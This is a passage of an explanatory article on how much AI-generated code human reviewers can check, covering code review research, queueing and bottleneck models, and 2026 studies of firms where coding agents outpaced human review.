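# Human review capacity for machine-generated code, models and research output

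## What does a human reviewer do, and how much could one check before AI?

Human review capacity is how much work the available reviewers can check, to a stated standard, in a given time. Software teams, scientific journals and mathematicians depend on it because they expect someone other than the author to read a program, paper or proof before they accept it. AI has sharply increased how much there is to read. Coding agents, AI systems that plan, write and submit software changes with little step-by-step direction, produce code faster than people can review it. Other AI systems write papers, proofs and parts of new AI models.

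In code review, a programmer reads a change that someone else wrote and decides whether to accept it. Researchers have measured this kind of review far more closely than any other, and they started decades before AI wrote code.

### From submission to merge

Suppose a programmer at an online shop finds that the checkout sometimes subtracts a discount twice. She edits thirty lines in two files and adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. She then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before the team accepts it. In a short description, she explains what she changed and why.

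*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google runs automatic tests and style checks on each code change before a human reviews it. If a check fails, the change's author must explicitly override it to proceed. The author then chooses a reviewer, or a tool suggests someone who recently edited or reviewed the same files.

The reviewer opens a display that marks the differences between the old and new code, and comments on particular lines, asking, for example, what happens if one order carries two different discounts. The author answers, or changes the code and uploads a new version, and the reviewer looks again. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as today's standard practice. It ends when the reviewer approves the pull request and someone merges it into the shared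 code, or when the team rejects it. A fault that gets through review into the shared code is called an escaped defect. If one is discovered, a programmer may revert the change by submitting a later one that undoes it. Researchers often count reverts as a rough sign of escaped defects.

The review loop is usually short. Over 80% of changes at Google needed at most one round of comments and fixes, and most drew no comment beyond the approval. Silent approvals were therefore already normal at a company that took review seriously, years before coding agents arrived. They are hard to interpret because the log looks the same whether the reviewer read every line of a good change and had nothing to add or gave a rubber-stamp approval, a formality without real checking. It therefore helps to count substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, separately.

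### What review is for

Most programmers would say that they review code to find faults. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), checked that belief at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects came first among the programmers' reasons, with 44% ranking it top, and improving the readability and consistency of the code came a close second. (The first-place votes in the paper add up to more than the number of respondents, so the order is safer than the percentages.)

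Only 14% of the comments were about defects, and most of those defects were simple logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case. Twice as many comments were about making the code tidier. The second-largest group came from people trying to understand the change, and consisted of questions about why the author had done something and the answers to them.

Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that understanding the code was the hard part of review and took most of the time. Survey respondents said that finding defects required deeper understanding than any other purpose of review, and about 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer. A reviewer who already knows the code can therefore check more of it in an hour than one who doesn't.

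Review also helps developers understand each other's code. The early Google employee who introduced the practice there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand. It also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code, so the knowledge stayed if someone left. Review also teaches newcomers. Google developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. And it keeps people accountable. Managers at Microsoft wanted no one to be able to alter the product in secret, and Google requires approval from an owner of the code. Even if a tool caught every bug, a team would still need review to ensure that a second person knew the code and had agreed to answer for it.

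### How fast people read, and how much they caught

The light, tool-based routine replaced much heavier formal inspections. Fagan described these in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, when IBM had been running them for about three years. A good team had four members: a trained moderator, preferably from another project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each studied the material alone. Then they met, and one of them paraphrased the work aloud while the others looked for errors. The moderator recorded and classified each error, but the team was not supposed to look for solutions in the meeting. The author made the repairs afterwards and the moderator checked them. If the repairs touched more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

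Modern code review has no meetings or fixed roles, and reviewers read when they have time. *Code Review is Work* (Cipriani, 2021) summarises a 2013 comparison by the software researchers Peter Rigby and Christian Bird, in which a change took ten days to get through inspection and about one day to get through modern review. Reviewers may spend little of that day reading. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) identifies delays before the first response and between acceptance and merging, and a change can wait during either without anyone looking at it.

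For systems programs, the difficult code that runs the machine itself, Fagan planned on 125 lines an hour for each person's private preparation and 150 lines an hour for the meeting. At those rates, a thousand lines took each participant nearly 15 hours and a team of four about 59 person-hours, not counting repairs. Fagan called these rates conservative. When the insurer Aetna inspected an ordinary business program in 1975, the participants prepared the code at 709 lines an hour and got through 539 an hour in the meeting. The speed at which programmers check code can therefore differ roughly fourfold, even under one procedure.

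The best-known limits for lighter review come from Cisco, the networking company, where SmartBear, a firm that sells review software, followed 50 developers for ten months. SmartBear's own account, in CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, covers 2,500 reviews that ended in 2006. The review tool logged the lines under review, the hours people spent and the defects they recorded. From these logs the company drew three recommendations:

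- review no more than 200 lines at a time, or 400 at the very most;
- read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour;
- stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

According to the study, a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. In a blog post about the study, Mike Conley quotes its finding that when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

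These numbers are widely repeated, but they deserve less confidence than they get. SmartBear had a tool to sell, and it has promoted the study on its website alongside a Cisco team's endorsement of that tool. The bigger problem is that the company judged how well reviewers were reading by defect density, the number of defects they logged per thousand lines, although nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Density may fall in a large change because the reviewer is tired or because the change has fewer defects per line. Sadowski and colleagues noticed that Google's largest changes often contained machine-generated code or big deletions, which drew fewer comments for good reasons. Speed has a similar problem. Reviewers must stop to write up the defects they find, so finding many defects may be as much a cause of slow review as a result of it.

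SmartBear faced this ambiguity too. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewer, and reviewers found almost no defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while explaining the changes, or the explanations had made the reviewers less careful. SmartBear read a random sample of 300 such reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. That check was sensible, but the short account describes no similar one for size or speed, and it leaves the statistical methods to the company's book. If the 3.2 million lines SmartBear reports are the lines that people reviewed, the average review also covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum.

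Review probably does become less effective as changes get larger and sessions get longer. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite large studies in which bigger changes drew a lower proportion of useful comments. Decades earlier, Fagan noticed that most teams caught fewer errors after two hours and recovered after a change of activity, so he limited the length of sessions. But the evidence can't support a sudden drop in effectiveness just past 400 lines. Duerschmid's online textbook, *Modern Code Review*, nonetheless teaches a "400-Line Rule" and describes such limits as rigid, citing the Cisco work together with the Microsoft and Google studies. The Microsoft and Google studies didn't measure how the share of faults found changes with size.

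Fagan defined the detection rate as the errors an inspection finds divided by all the errors present beforehand. At Aetna, inspections of design and code together found 38 errors per thousand lines. Later testing found another 8, and none turned up in the acceptance test or six months of use, which gives a detection rate of 82%. In one systems project at IBM, the two inspections found about two thirds of all the errors reported during development. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the totals leave out errors that nobody noticed. They also come from single projects and from Fagan, the method's chief advocate, who warned that IBM's results would not represent every situation. Even so, careful groups following a demanding procedure missed about a fifth to a third of the known errors.

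The Microsoft and Google studies of lighter review don't measure how many defects reviewers missed, because the true total is known only when an experimenter plants the faults. At Microsoft, 14% of review comments concerned defects. In Google's survey, 2 of 44 developers said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug.

### Why review kept pace

Before AI, few teams had to plan their review capacity in any detail, because reading code took much less time than writing it. At Aetna, two programmers needed 46.5 programmer-days to design, write and test 4,439 lines, or about 95 lines a day each, including inspection meetings. At the speeds Aetna recorded, each participant could prepare for the inspection and inspect the finished code in under 15 hours, or about an hour and a half for each week of a programmer's output. Writing took longer because programmers had to work out what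 to write, and reviewers could skip most of that work.

Programmers also reviewed each other's code. The median Google developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. Hiring another programmer therefore gave a team another reviewer, and programmers added nothing to the review queue while they were reviewing.

From 2014 to 2016, the median developer at Google spent only 2.6 hours a week reviewing code, even though the company accepted about 20,000 changes on an ordinary workday. Sadowski and colleagues, who used the logs of 9 million reviewed changes from that period, found that the median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. Small changes got a first response in less than an hour and very large ones in about five hours. The median review took under four hours from start to finish, compared with about 15 to 20 hours at Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the Chrome OS project.

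The counts and waiting times are about as reliable as such data get, because the tool recorded them automatically rather than relying on memory. But they come from one company with strict habits, where most of the researchers worked, and they exclude changes that had no reviewer. The hours are less reliable because the researchers estimated them by adding up each person's actions on a change over five weeks in late 2016, counting gaps of up to ten minutes as continuous review. This measures time spent around the code, not how closely anyone was reading.

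What could one person check, then, with more time than that? The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' 2026 survey at a large software company reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week. Multiplying those hours by the old recommended rates gives:

| Reading rate | Lines in 6 hours | Lines in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan's rates for systems code, preparation and meeting together (about 68 lines an hour) | 410 | 680 |
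| Fagan's meeting rate alone (150 lines an hour) | 900 | 1,500 |
| The Cisco study's guideline (400 lines an hour) | 2,400 | 4,000 |

Even the most generous row amounts to only six to ten pull requests of 400 lines each. It also assumes that the reviewer spends every minute reading new code at full attention, and never rechecks revised versions or talks to the author. Google's figures suggest how much time this leaves out. Dividing the median 2.6 hours by the median four changes gives around 40 minutes per change, even though half of all changes altered 24 lines or fewer. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but at that pace six to ten hours would cover about nine to fifteen ordinary changes a week.

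## When does review become the bottleneck, and has it?

AI coding tools give reviewers more changes to read, and waiting times climb well before a team runs out of reviewing time. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how steeply. Suppose that a team can review μ changes a week and that λ new ones arrive. In the simplest model, as long as λ stays below μ, the average change takes

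$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

weeks from submission to the end of its review. For a team that can review 100 changes in a 40-hour week, this gives:

| New changes a week | Average time to finish review | Finished within one 8-hour day | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 minutes | over 99% | 1 |
| 80 | 2 hours | 98% | 4 |
| 95 | 8 hours | 63% | 19 |
| 99 | 40 hours | 18% | 99 |
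| 110 | keeps rising | keeps falling | grows by 10 a week |

An increase from 80 changes to 95 is only 19%, but it makes the average change take four times as long because work arrives unevenly. A team that is 95% busy needs much longer to clear a busy morning's changes than a team with time to spare, and it can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one.

If more than 100 changes arrive each week, the backlog keeps growing, because the team can review only 100. After ten weeks at 110, about 100 extra changes are waiting, which is a full week's work. Review is then the bottleneck in the strict sense, because writing more code adds to the backlog without increasing the amount of finished work.

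The model assumes that changes arrive at random around a steady average, that review times vary randomly, and that the whole team acts as one reviewer who takes changes in order. Real teams are usually slower. Ten people who each spend four hours on a change have the same total capacity as that single reviewer, but the average times become about 5 hours at 80 changes a week and 11 hours at 95, because they can't divide the reading of one change among themselves. If only one person may approve changes to the payment code, that person's backlog can grow while colleagues have nothing to review.

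The model also includes only one review per change. If a quarter of changes need a second full review, 80 submissions require 100 reviews, and the team that had two-hour waits has no spare capacity. So AI can overload reviewers by sending them more changes (a higher λ) or changes that take more work to check (a lower μ). Reviewers can also raise μ by reading less carefully, which would look like an improvement in the formula.

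### Why the slowest step matters most

Suppose a feature takes ten days: four to write, three to review and correct, and three to test and release. If AI cut the writing time to zero, six days would remain, so the feature would be ready at most 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. When different people work on the steps at the same time, the slowest step, which economists call a weak link, limits the team's output. A team that can write 300 changes a week, review 100 and release 150 will deliver 100 a week.

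In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) turned this argument into a formula they could compare with data. They treat software as passing through six stages, from lines of code to finished releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing or coordinating. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 0, neither can replace the other, so ten changes with enough review for six give six finished changes. As σ rises, extra code makes up for more of the missing effort.

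If the previous stage produces A times as much as before and the effort at the current stage stays the same, the current stage's output grows by a factor of

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here θ measures how strongly the stage responds to a small increase in what it receives. When σ is below 1, G has a ceiling however large A becomes. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25 and θ at about 0.75. With those values, even an unlimited supply from one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. They compare this ceiling with a simpler one from the economist Charles Jones, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. In Jones's version, fully automating tasks that make up a share s of spending raises output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), so automating tasks that make up half of spending can at most double output.

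These ceilings hold only while human effort at the later stages stays as productive as it was. In the same model, AI output counts only up to φ times the hours people spend reviewing it. If AI code takes half as long to check, φ doubles and the same reviewers can handle twice as much. If φ grows without limit, nobody needs to review and the weak link moves to a later stage. In the model, unreviewed AI output counts for nothing, but a real team can merge code that nobody has read.

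### What happened at firms that adopted agents

Data from 2026 show that review became slower and more laborious at companies that adopted coding agents. The data are less clear on how much this has reduced the amount of work they finish.

The most direct evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a paper by two Harvard economists. It uses records from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineering teams' work. The 4 August version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking work. The economists could therefore follow a piece of work from the code to the finished task.

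Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials took longer at some firms than at others. Chen and Stratton used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how each firm's work changed after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted. This comparison gives the effect of the tools only if work at both groups of firms would have changed similarly without them. A firm that hired a new head of engineering, bought coding agents and tightened its approval rules in the same month would violate that assumption.

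They looked separately at coding agents and at assistants, which only suggest code while a programmer works:

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed Jira tasks and projects | small, not significant | small, not significant |

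After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%. Size alone probably doesn't explain the extra comments and revisions. More likely, agents' first drafts needed more correction, or reviewers trusted them less and checked them more closely. Chen and Stratton's model allows for the first possibility, because AI in it can change the quality of code as well as the quantity.

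In the queue model, a 23% increase would take the example team from 80 changes a week to about 98, and its average time from 2 hours to more than 20, even if each review took no more work than before. A team that started at 60 changes would go to 74, and its average time would rise only from an hour to an hour and a half. The same tool could therefore cause long delays for one team and short ones for another, and an average over hundreds of firms hides this difference.

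Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed work from agents, so the true effect could be zero or, say, 8%. Even if it were 12%, about half of the increase in pull requests would not have turned into finished tasks. Chen and Stratton also checked whether tasks had become bigger by training a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and the average predicted length didn't change.

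Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes the new data as 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, up to August 2026. The five extra months matter because firms were still learning to use agents in the first period and the agents were improving quickly. Woodruff had argued days earlier that programmers now produce code faster than they can read it. He takes the update as support for that claim, but it also convinced him that another of his claims was wrong.

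### Larger changes and slower reviews at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9% over one year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines for others to review.

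Suppose the example team started with only 50 changes a week, half its capacity. A 51% increase brings that to about 76. Each change is also twice as long, so at the old reading speed the team can now review only about 49 a week. The team used to be idle half the time and now receives over 50% more changes than it can review.

Reviewers can spend more hours on review. Google measured 2.6 hours a week in the 2010s, and Newman and colleagues found six to ten in 2026, a range that includes triple Google's figure. The two figures come from different companies and methods, so they can't show that AI caused the difference. But they suggest that teams had some room to absorb more code by reviewing for longer. Teams can't keep adding hours, because reviewers also have to write code, plan and attend meetings.

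Meta's reviewers have not fully kept up. Adams and colleagues say that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, though they don't say by how much in the text. In the queue model, the share that the team finishes within one working day drops from 98% to 63% as arrivals rise from 80 to 95, which is still below capacity. Meta's falling share is therefore a good early warning, but it doesn't by itself show that more code is arriving than the company can review.

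Adams and colleagues also found thousands of changes awaiting review in some large groups. A large group can have a long queue even when its reviewers are keeping up, because the average number of changes waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. For example, a group that submits 5,000 changes in a five-day week and reviews each in a day will always have about 1,000 open. An outsider would need to know whether the number kept rising from month to month to tell whether reviewers were falling behind.

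Meta had a practical reason to publish these figures, because it used them to introduce a system it built to approve low-risk changes without human review. Its logs are probably reliable on the number and size of changes. The share due to agents is less certain because, as Adams and colleagues point out, people also use AI to write changes that are logged as human work.

### From lines of code to releases

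Demirer and colleagues studied a later stage, the release of software versions that people can download. They combined the public work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, with Microsoft's confidential records of who used its AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who were also using AI without the researchers knowing.

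The authors separated three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents take a task, work alone and return a pull request. The table gives the increase in each measure 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and the last column adds the effects of all three.

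| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | about 30% |

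News coverage usually takes its numbers from the last column. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), for example, reports 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The often-repeated comparison of 741% more lines with 20% more releases applies only to interactive agents.

The last column adds the effect on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the effects on people who adopted agents in 2025, even though nobody in the study was observed going through all three steps. The total for releases includes no effect from autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Leaving those agents out of both totals gives 145% more commits and 30% more releases, a slightly smaller gap.

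The 20% estimate for interactive agents also varies by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero, with wide margins of error. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code was better at getting software finished or attracted more capable developers.

The tools probably caused much of the increase in code. People often adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which could make any tool seem to increase output, so the study ran the same comparison for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription was followed by a burst of activity that soon disappeared. Docker, a tool for packaging software, led to a lasting 23% increase in commits, compared with 109% for interactive agents.

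The shrinking gains are harder to attribute to review, because most of the shrinkage happens before any reviewer opens the work. With interactive agents, lines of code rose by 741%, files by 187%, commits by 109%, and pull requests opened, whether or not they were accepted, by 65%. Only the drop from 65% to 20% at release can involve a reviewer's decision, and that drop also includes everything between acceptance and release.

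A June 2026 blog post, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, applies Amdahl's law to the commit and release figures. It finds that the results for both autocomplete and interactive agents fit a process in which AI sped up only about a third of the work. This is a helpful picture, but the other two thirds would include testing, design and publishing as well as review.

The elasticity of 0.25 has the same limitation. Demirer and colleagues fitted it to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing code, so any effect it has on later stages must come through writing. From the 228% increase in lines, the formula predicts gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the five later stages. The measured gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. The match is good, but the researchers chose two numbers to fit five, assumed that every stage works alike, and call the exercise suggestive.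 It supports the idea that later work limits the benefit of faster coding, but doesn't show which later work is responsible.

### Other explanations for the missing output

Some of the extra code may not have been worth much. The Apple App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that new apps got no more ratings in total in their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers can't tell whether the new apps were worse or whether users had no attention left for them. These apps had already been published, so a shortage of code reviewers did not keep people from using them.

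AI also tends to write longer code than people, which inflates the line count. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may affect the lower stages but argue that it can't explain the drop from commits to releases. They also checked whether people had started splitting the same work into smaller commits, and found that the average commit had not shrunk.

These percentages give a casual programmer as much weight as a very productive one, and casual programmers gained most. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The real increase in code for reviewers to read may therefore be much smaller than the headline figures. The weighting can't account for all of the shrinkage,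 because the same pattern appears at different levels of previous activity.

Testing and release can hold up work that reviewers have already approved. Jira marks a task as finished only when the code is in use, so a slow release process would lower Chen and Stratton's measure even if every review were instant. Releases in the GitHub data rose gradually after adoption, as they would if turning new code into a finished version took months.

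Deciding what to build can also be the bottleneck. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly argues that coding was never the main constraint, and lists product decisions, design, quality testing, legal compliance and release procedures among the real ones. Its evidence includes 28 million automated build and test runs at CircleCI, a company that provides them. Activity grew strongly on the separate copies of code where programmers try out changes, but stayed flat or fell on the main shared copy.

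That pattern fits a delay before merging better than a delay in releasing. If release procedures were the main problem, merged code would pile up on the shared copy. Review and automated testing both come before merging, and either could cause the delay. The article also quotes Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as the team's bottlenecks. She listed the automated build and test systems among the places under strain. This is one manager's account, but her team uses coding agents about as heavily as any.

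The strongest reason to think review was part of the problem in Chen and Stratton's data is that reviews became longer and drew more comments at the same firms where completed tasks didn't increase. A shortage of good ideas would explain the lack of increase but not the change in reviews. The study's other results would fit almost any constraint that comes after coding.

The measures of finished work are weak too. A project that releases monthly can double the improvements in each release without changing the number of releases. Downloads measure popularity, but a program that saves a hospital thousands of hours may have few users. Demirer and colleagues had no data on the outcomes of software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might appear. Chen and Stratton's count of completed tasks covers such work, and their check on task size makes it more convincing than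 a raw count. But that check uses a program trained to predict how long a task will take, which may miss improvements in how well someone did it.

Some evidence suggests that review has not become the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of pull requests merged each month in public GitHub projects rose well above its earlier trend from early 2025. At one company that ordered its programmers to double their output with AI, the number of merged pull requests did double. The amount of code a team can accept isn't fixed, because reviewers can work longer or check less. In public projects, a programmer working alone may have no reviewer at all.

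A better test would add reviewing capacity and change nothing else. If review was the bottleneck, finished work should increase. If testing or planning was, finished work should stay the same while approved changes pile up further along. Meta's automatic approvals come closest to this test because they remove routine changes from the human queue, but Adams and colleagues measured how much sooner those changes closed, not whether Meta finished more work.

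## What do reviewers do when they cannot keep up?

Reviewers who receive more changes than they can read must work longer, let the queue grow, read less closely or let some changes through unread. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of how a whole workforce responds. It studies the company that ordered its programmers to double their output with AI.

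### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The firm was already keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on tools. The officer and his colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of when each developer used Claude Code or Cursor, an AI code editor.

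The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The researchers estimated how much of this increase came from AI using difference-in-differences, as Chen and Stratton did, but compared developers instead of firms. Output rose by about 12% at adoption and kept growing with use, to about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. This estimate is cautious because it excludes anything that raised everybody's output in the same month, but it is also uncertain because developers chose when to start. Other standard methods gave average effects of adoption from 14% to 42%.

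Reviewers had more to read. A target like this gives people a reason to split the same work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. The number of active programmers also seems to have grown by about half, because output per person doubled while the total roughly tripled. So hiring still added reviewers as fast as programmers, as it had before AI. But each programmer submitted twice as much, so each reviewer received about twice as many changes. Measured in lines, the load per reviewer grew by a factor of roughly 2.4.

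The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning at least one written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved silently stayed near 50%. Because the total number of pull requests grew so fast, these percentages don't show how the number of reviews changed. The table applies them to a company that starts with 100 pull requests and ends with 310.

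| Human review | Out of 100 before | Out of 310 after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

The number of substantive reviews rose, but only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. One person could manage far more than three a month, so the figure probably reflects how much time people were willing to take from their own coding and how often they thought a change deserved a comment.

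AI reviewers covered much of the rest. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, passing the share with human review within months of the order. Late in the period, the company also began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. Some of the 99 changes in the bottom row therefore skipped human review because the company allowed it, not because a tired reviewer approved them without checking properly.

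Reviewers also did not single out AI-written code for lighter treatment. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. But by the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the label, so a general decline in human review was mostly a decline in the review of AI-written code.

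A manager looking at the company's overall waiting times could easily miss this. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more from start to finish. Times then improved in early 2026, which made it look as if reviewers had caught up. But among pull requests that received a substantive review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests received a substantive review.

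### What stable merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues found little evidence that the code got worse, though one would expect it to if so many changes skipped careful review. The company merged about 91% of pull requests at the start and 85% at the end. We can infer almost nothing about quality from these rates, because a team that checks less will also reject less.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after merging, and they fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If the lack of review had let through serious faults that tests and AI reviewers also missed, some would have broken the product within days, and programmers would have had to undo the changes. A sudden collapse in quality should therefore have raised the revert rate.

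The researchers also checked how often an author opened a bug fix in the same project within a week of merging a change. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes. But the same authors also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so most of the increase in bug fixes was due to their being busier. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Harm that takes longer to appear could pass all of these checks. As a company grows and merges more changes, its revert rate can fall even when its code is no better. Suppose programmers merge 1,000 changes in January, and 20 prove faulty and get reverted in March. Those reverts are 2% of March's changes if the company merges 1,000 that month, but 1.3% if it merges 1,500. Programmers also repair many faults with a new change instead of a revert, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Code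 that duplicates something the program already does will never trigger a revert, but it will slow down everyone who works on it later.

The study's increase in bug fixes is less reassuring than its revert rate and deserves at least as much attention. By April 2026, AI use had raised bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Developers may finally have had time to fix old bugs. AI tools also write more regular titles, which made fixes easier for the researchers to recognise. But some of the fixes could be repairs to the new code, and He and colleagues couldn't tell without the company's bug reports.

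Reverts may also be a poor measure of what human reviewers contribute. If only about one review comment in seven concerned a defect, as Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft, the company could lose much of its substantive review with little effect on reverts. The code would be less tidy and a second person would understand it less well, but nobody measured either effect.

A reviewer may also have good reasons to approve a change without comment. An AI reviewer may have commented within minutes, so the author fixed the obvious problems before a person looked. Colleagues may have already discussed the change in person. Nor does a comment prove careful reading, because a reviewer can ask for a clearer variable name and overlook a missing password check. The study can't distinguish careful silent approvals from careless ones because it has no record of how long people spent reading each change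 and no test with planted faults.

All of this evidence comes from one firm with generous budgets, many new projects and a public target. He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Those conditions probably also put unusual pressure on its reviewers.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers whether they were content with the reviews they gave, which logs can't show. They interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 people in July and August 2026 at a large, unnamed software company (three of the four authors work at Microsoft). The table shows how often respondents had certain experiences, and how those who had worked before AI-assisted coding thought things had changed.

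| Experience | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

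Review also drained people more than it used to, according to 56% of those asked, while 24% disagreed. In addition, 53% said they had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said that reading line by line had suddenly become unbearable.

Authors who can't explain their changes are a bigger problem than their place at the bottom of the table suggests. Understanding a change was already the hard part of review before AI, and the author was the person to ask. Several of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said authors now told them, in effect, that the AI had done it that way. One felt they were coaching an AI through a human go-between. Reviewers also used to save effort by reading a trusted colleague's work less closely, but they can't rely on that when they don't know how much of the code the colleague has read. One interviewee said every change now needed as much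 scrutiny as an intern's.

Some of the shallower reading is deliberate. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. A reviewer who leaves small errors to software and asks whether the change should exist may write fewer comments and still do a useful review. But many of these people also said they were doing less than they wanted, so not all of the shallower reading is by choice.

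These answers have weaknesses. Only 9% of those who received the survey gave usable answers, and 6% finished it. People struggling with review may have been more likely to respond, or they may have been too busy. The researchers invited people who had recently posted a comment in the company's code system, which left out anyone who only approved code without commenting. They showed each question to only some respondents, so the figures on fatigue and patience come from 322 of the 2,590 respondents. Most interviewees had the heaviest review loads, and the company's ordinary reviewers were less likely to complain of disrespectful authors and ignored comments.

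Another problem is that respondents had to compare their patience now with their patience a few years ago, from memory. But they said, by 47% to 20%, that descriptions lacking context had become less common, and they reported no overall change in how often changes lacked evidence of testing. These answers make it less likely that respondents were just joining in a common complaint in the rest of the survey. People who used AI review tools found it no easier to keep up.

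### How attention fails in other jobs

Decades of experiments suggest that even willing, rested people check badly when faults are rare and a machine is usually right. The best-known experiments involved watching clocks, screening luggage and working in cockpits, so we can use them to identify what might go wrong in code review, but not to estimate how often.

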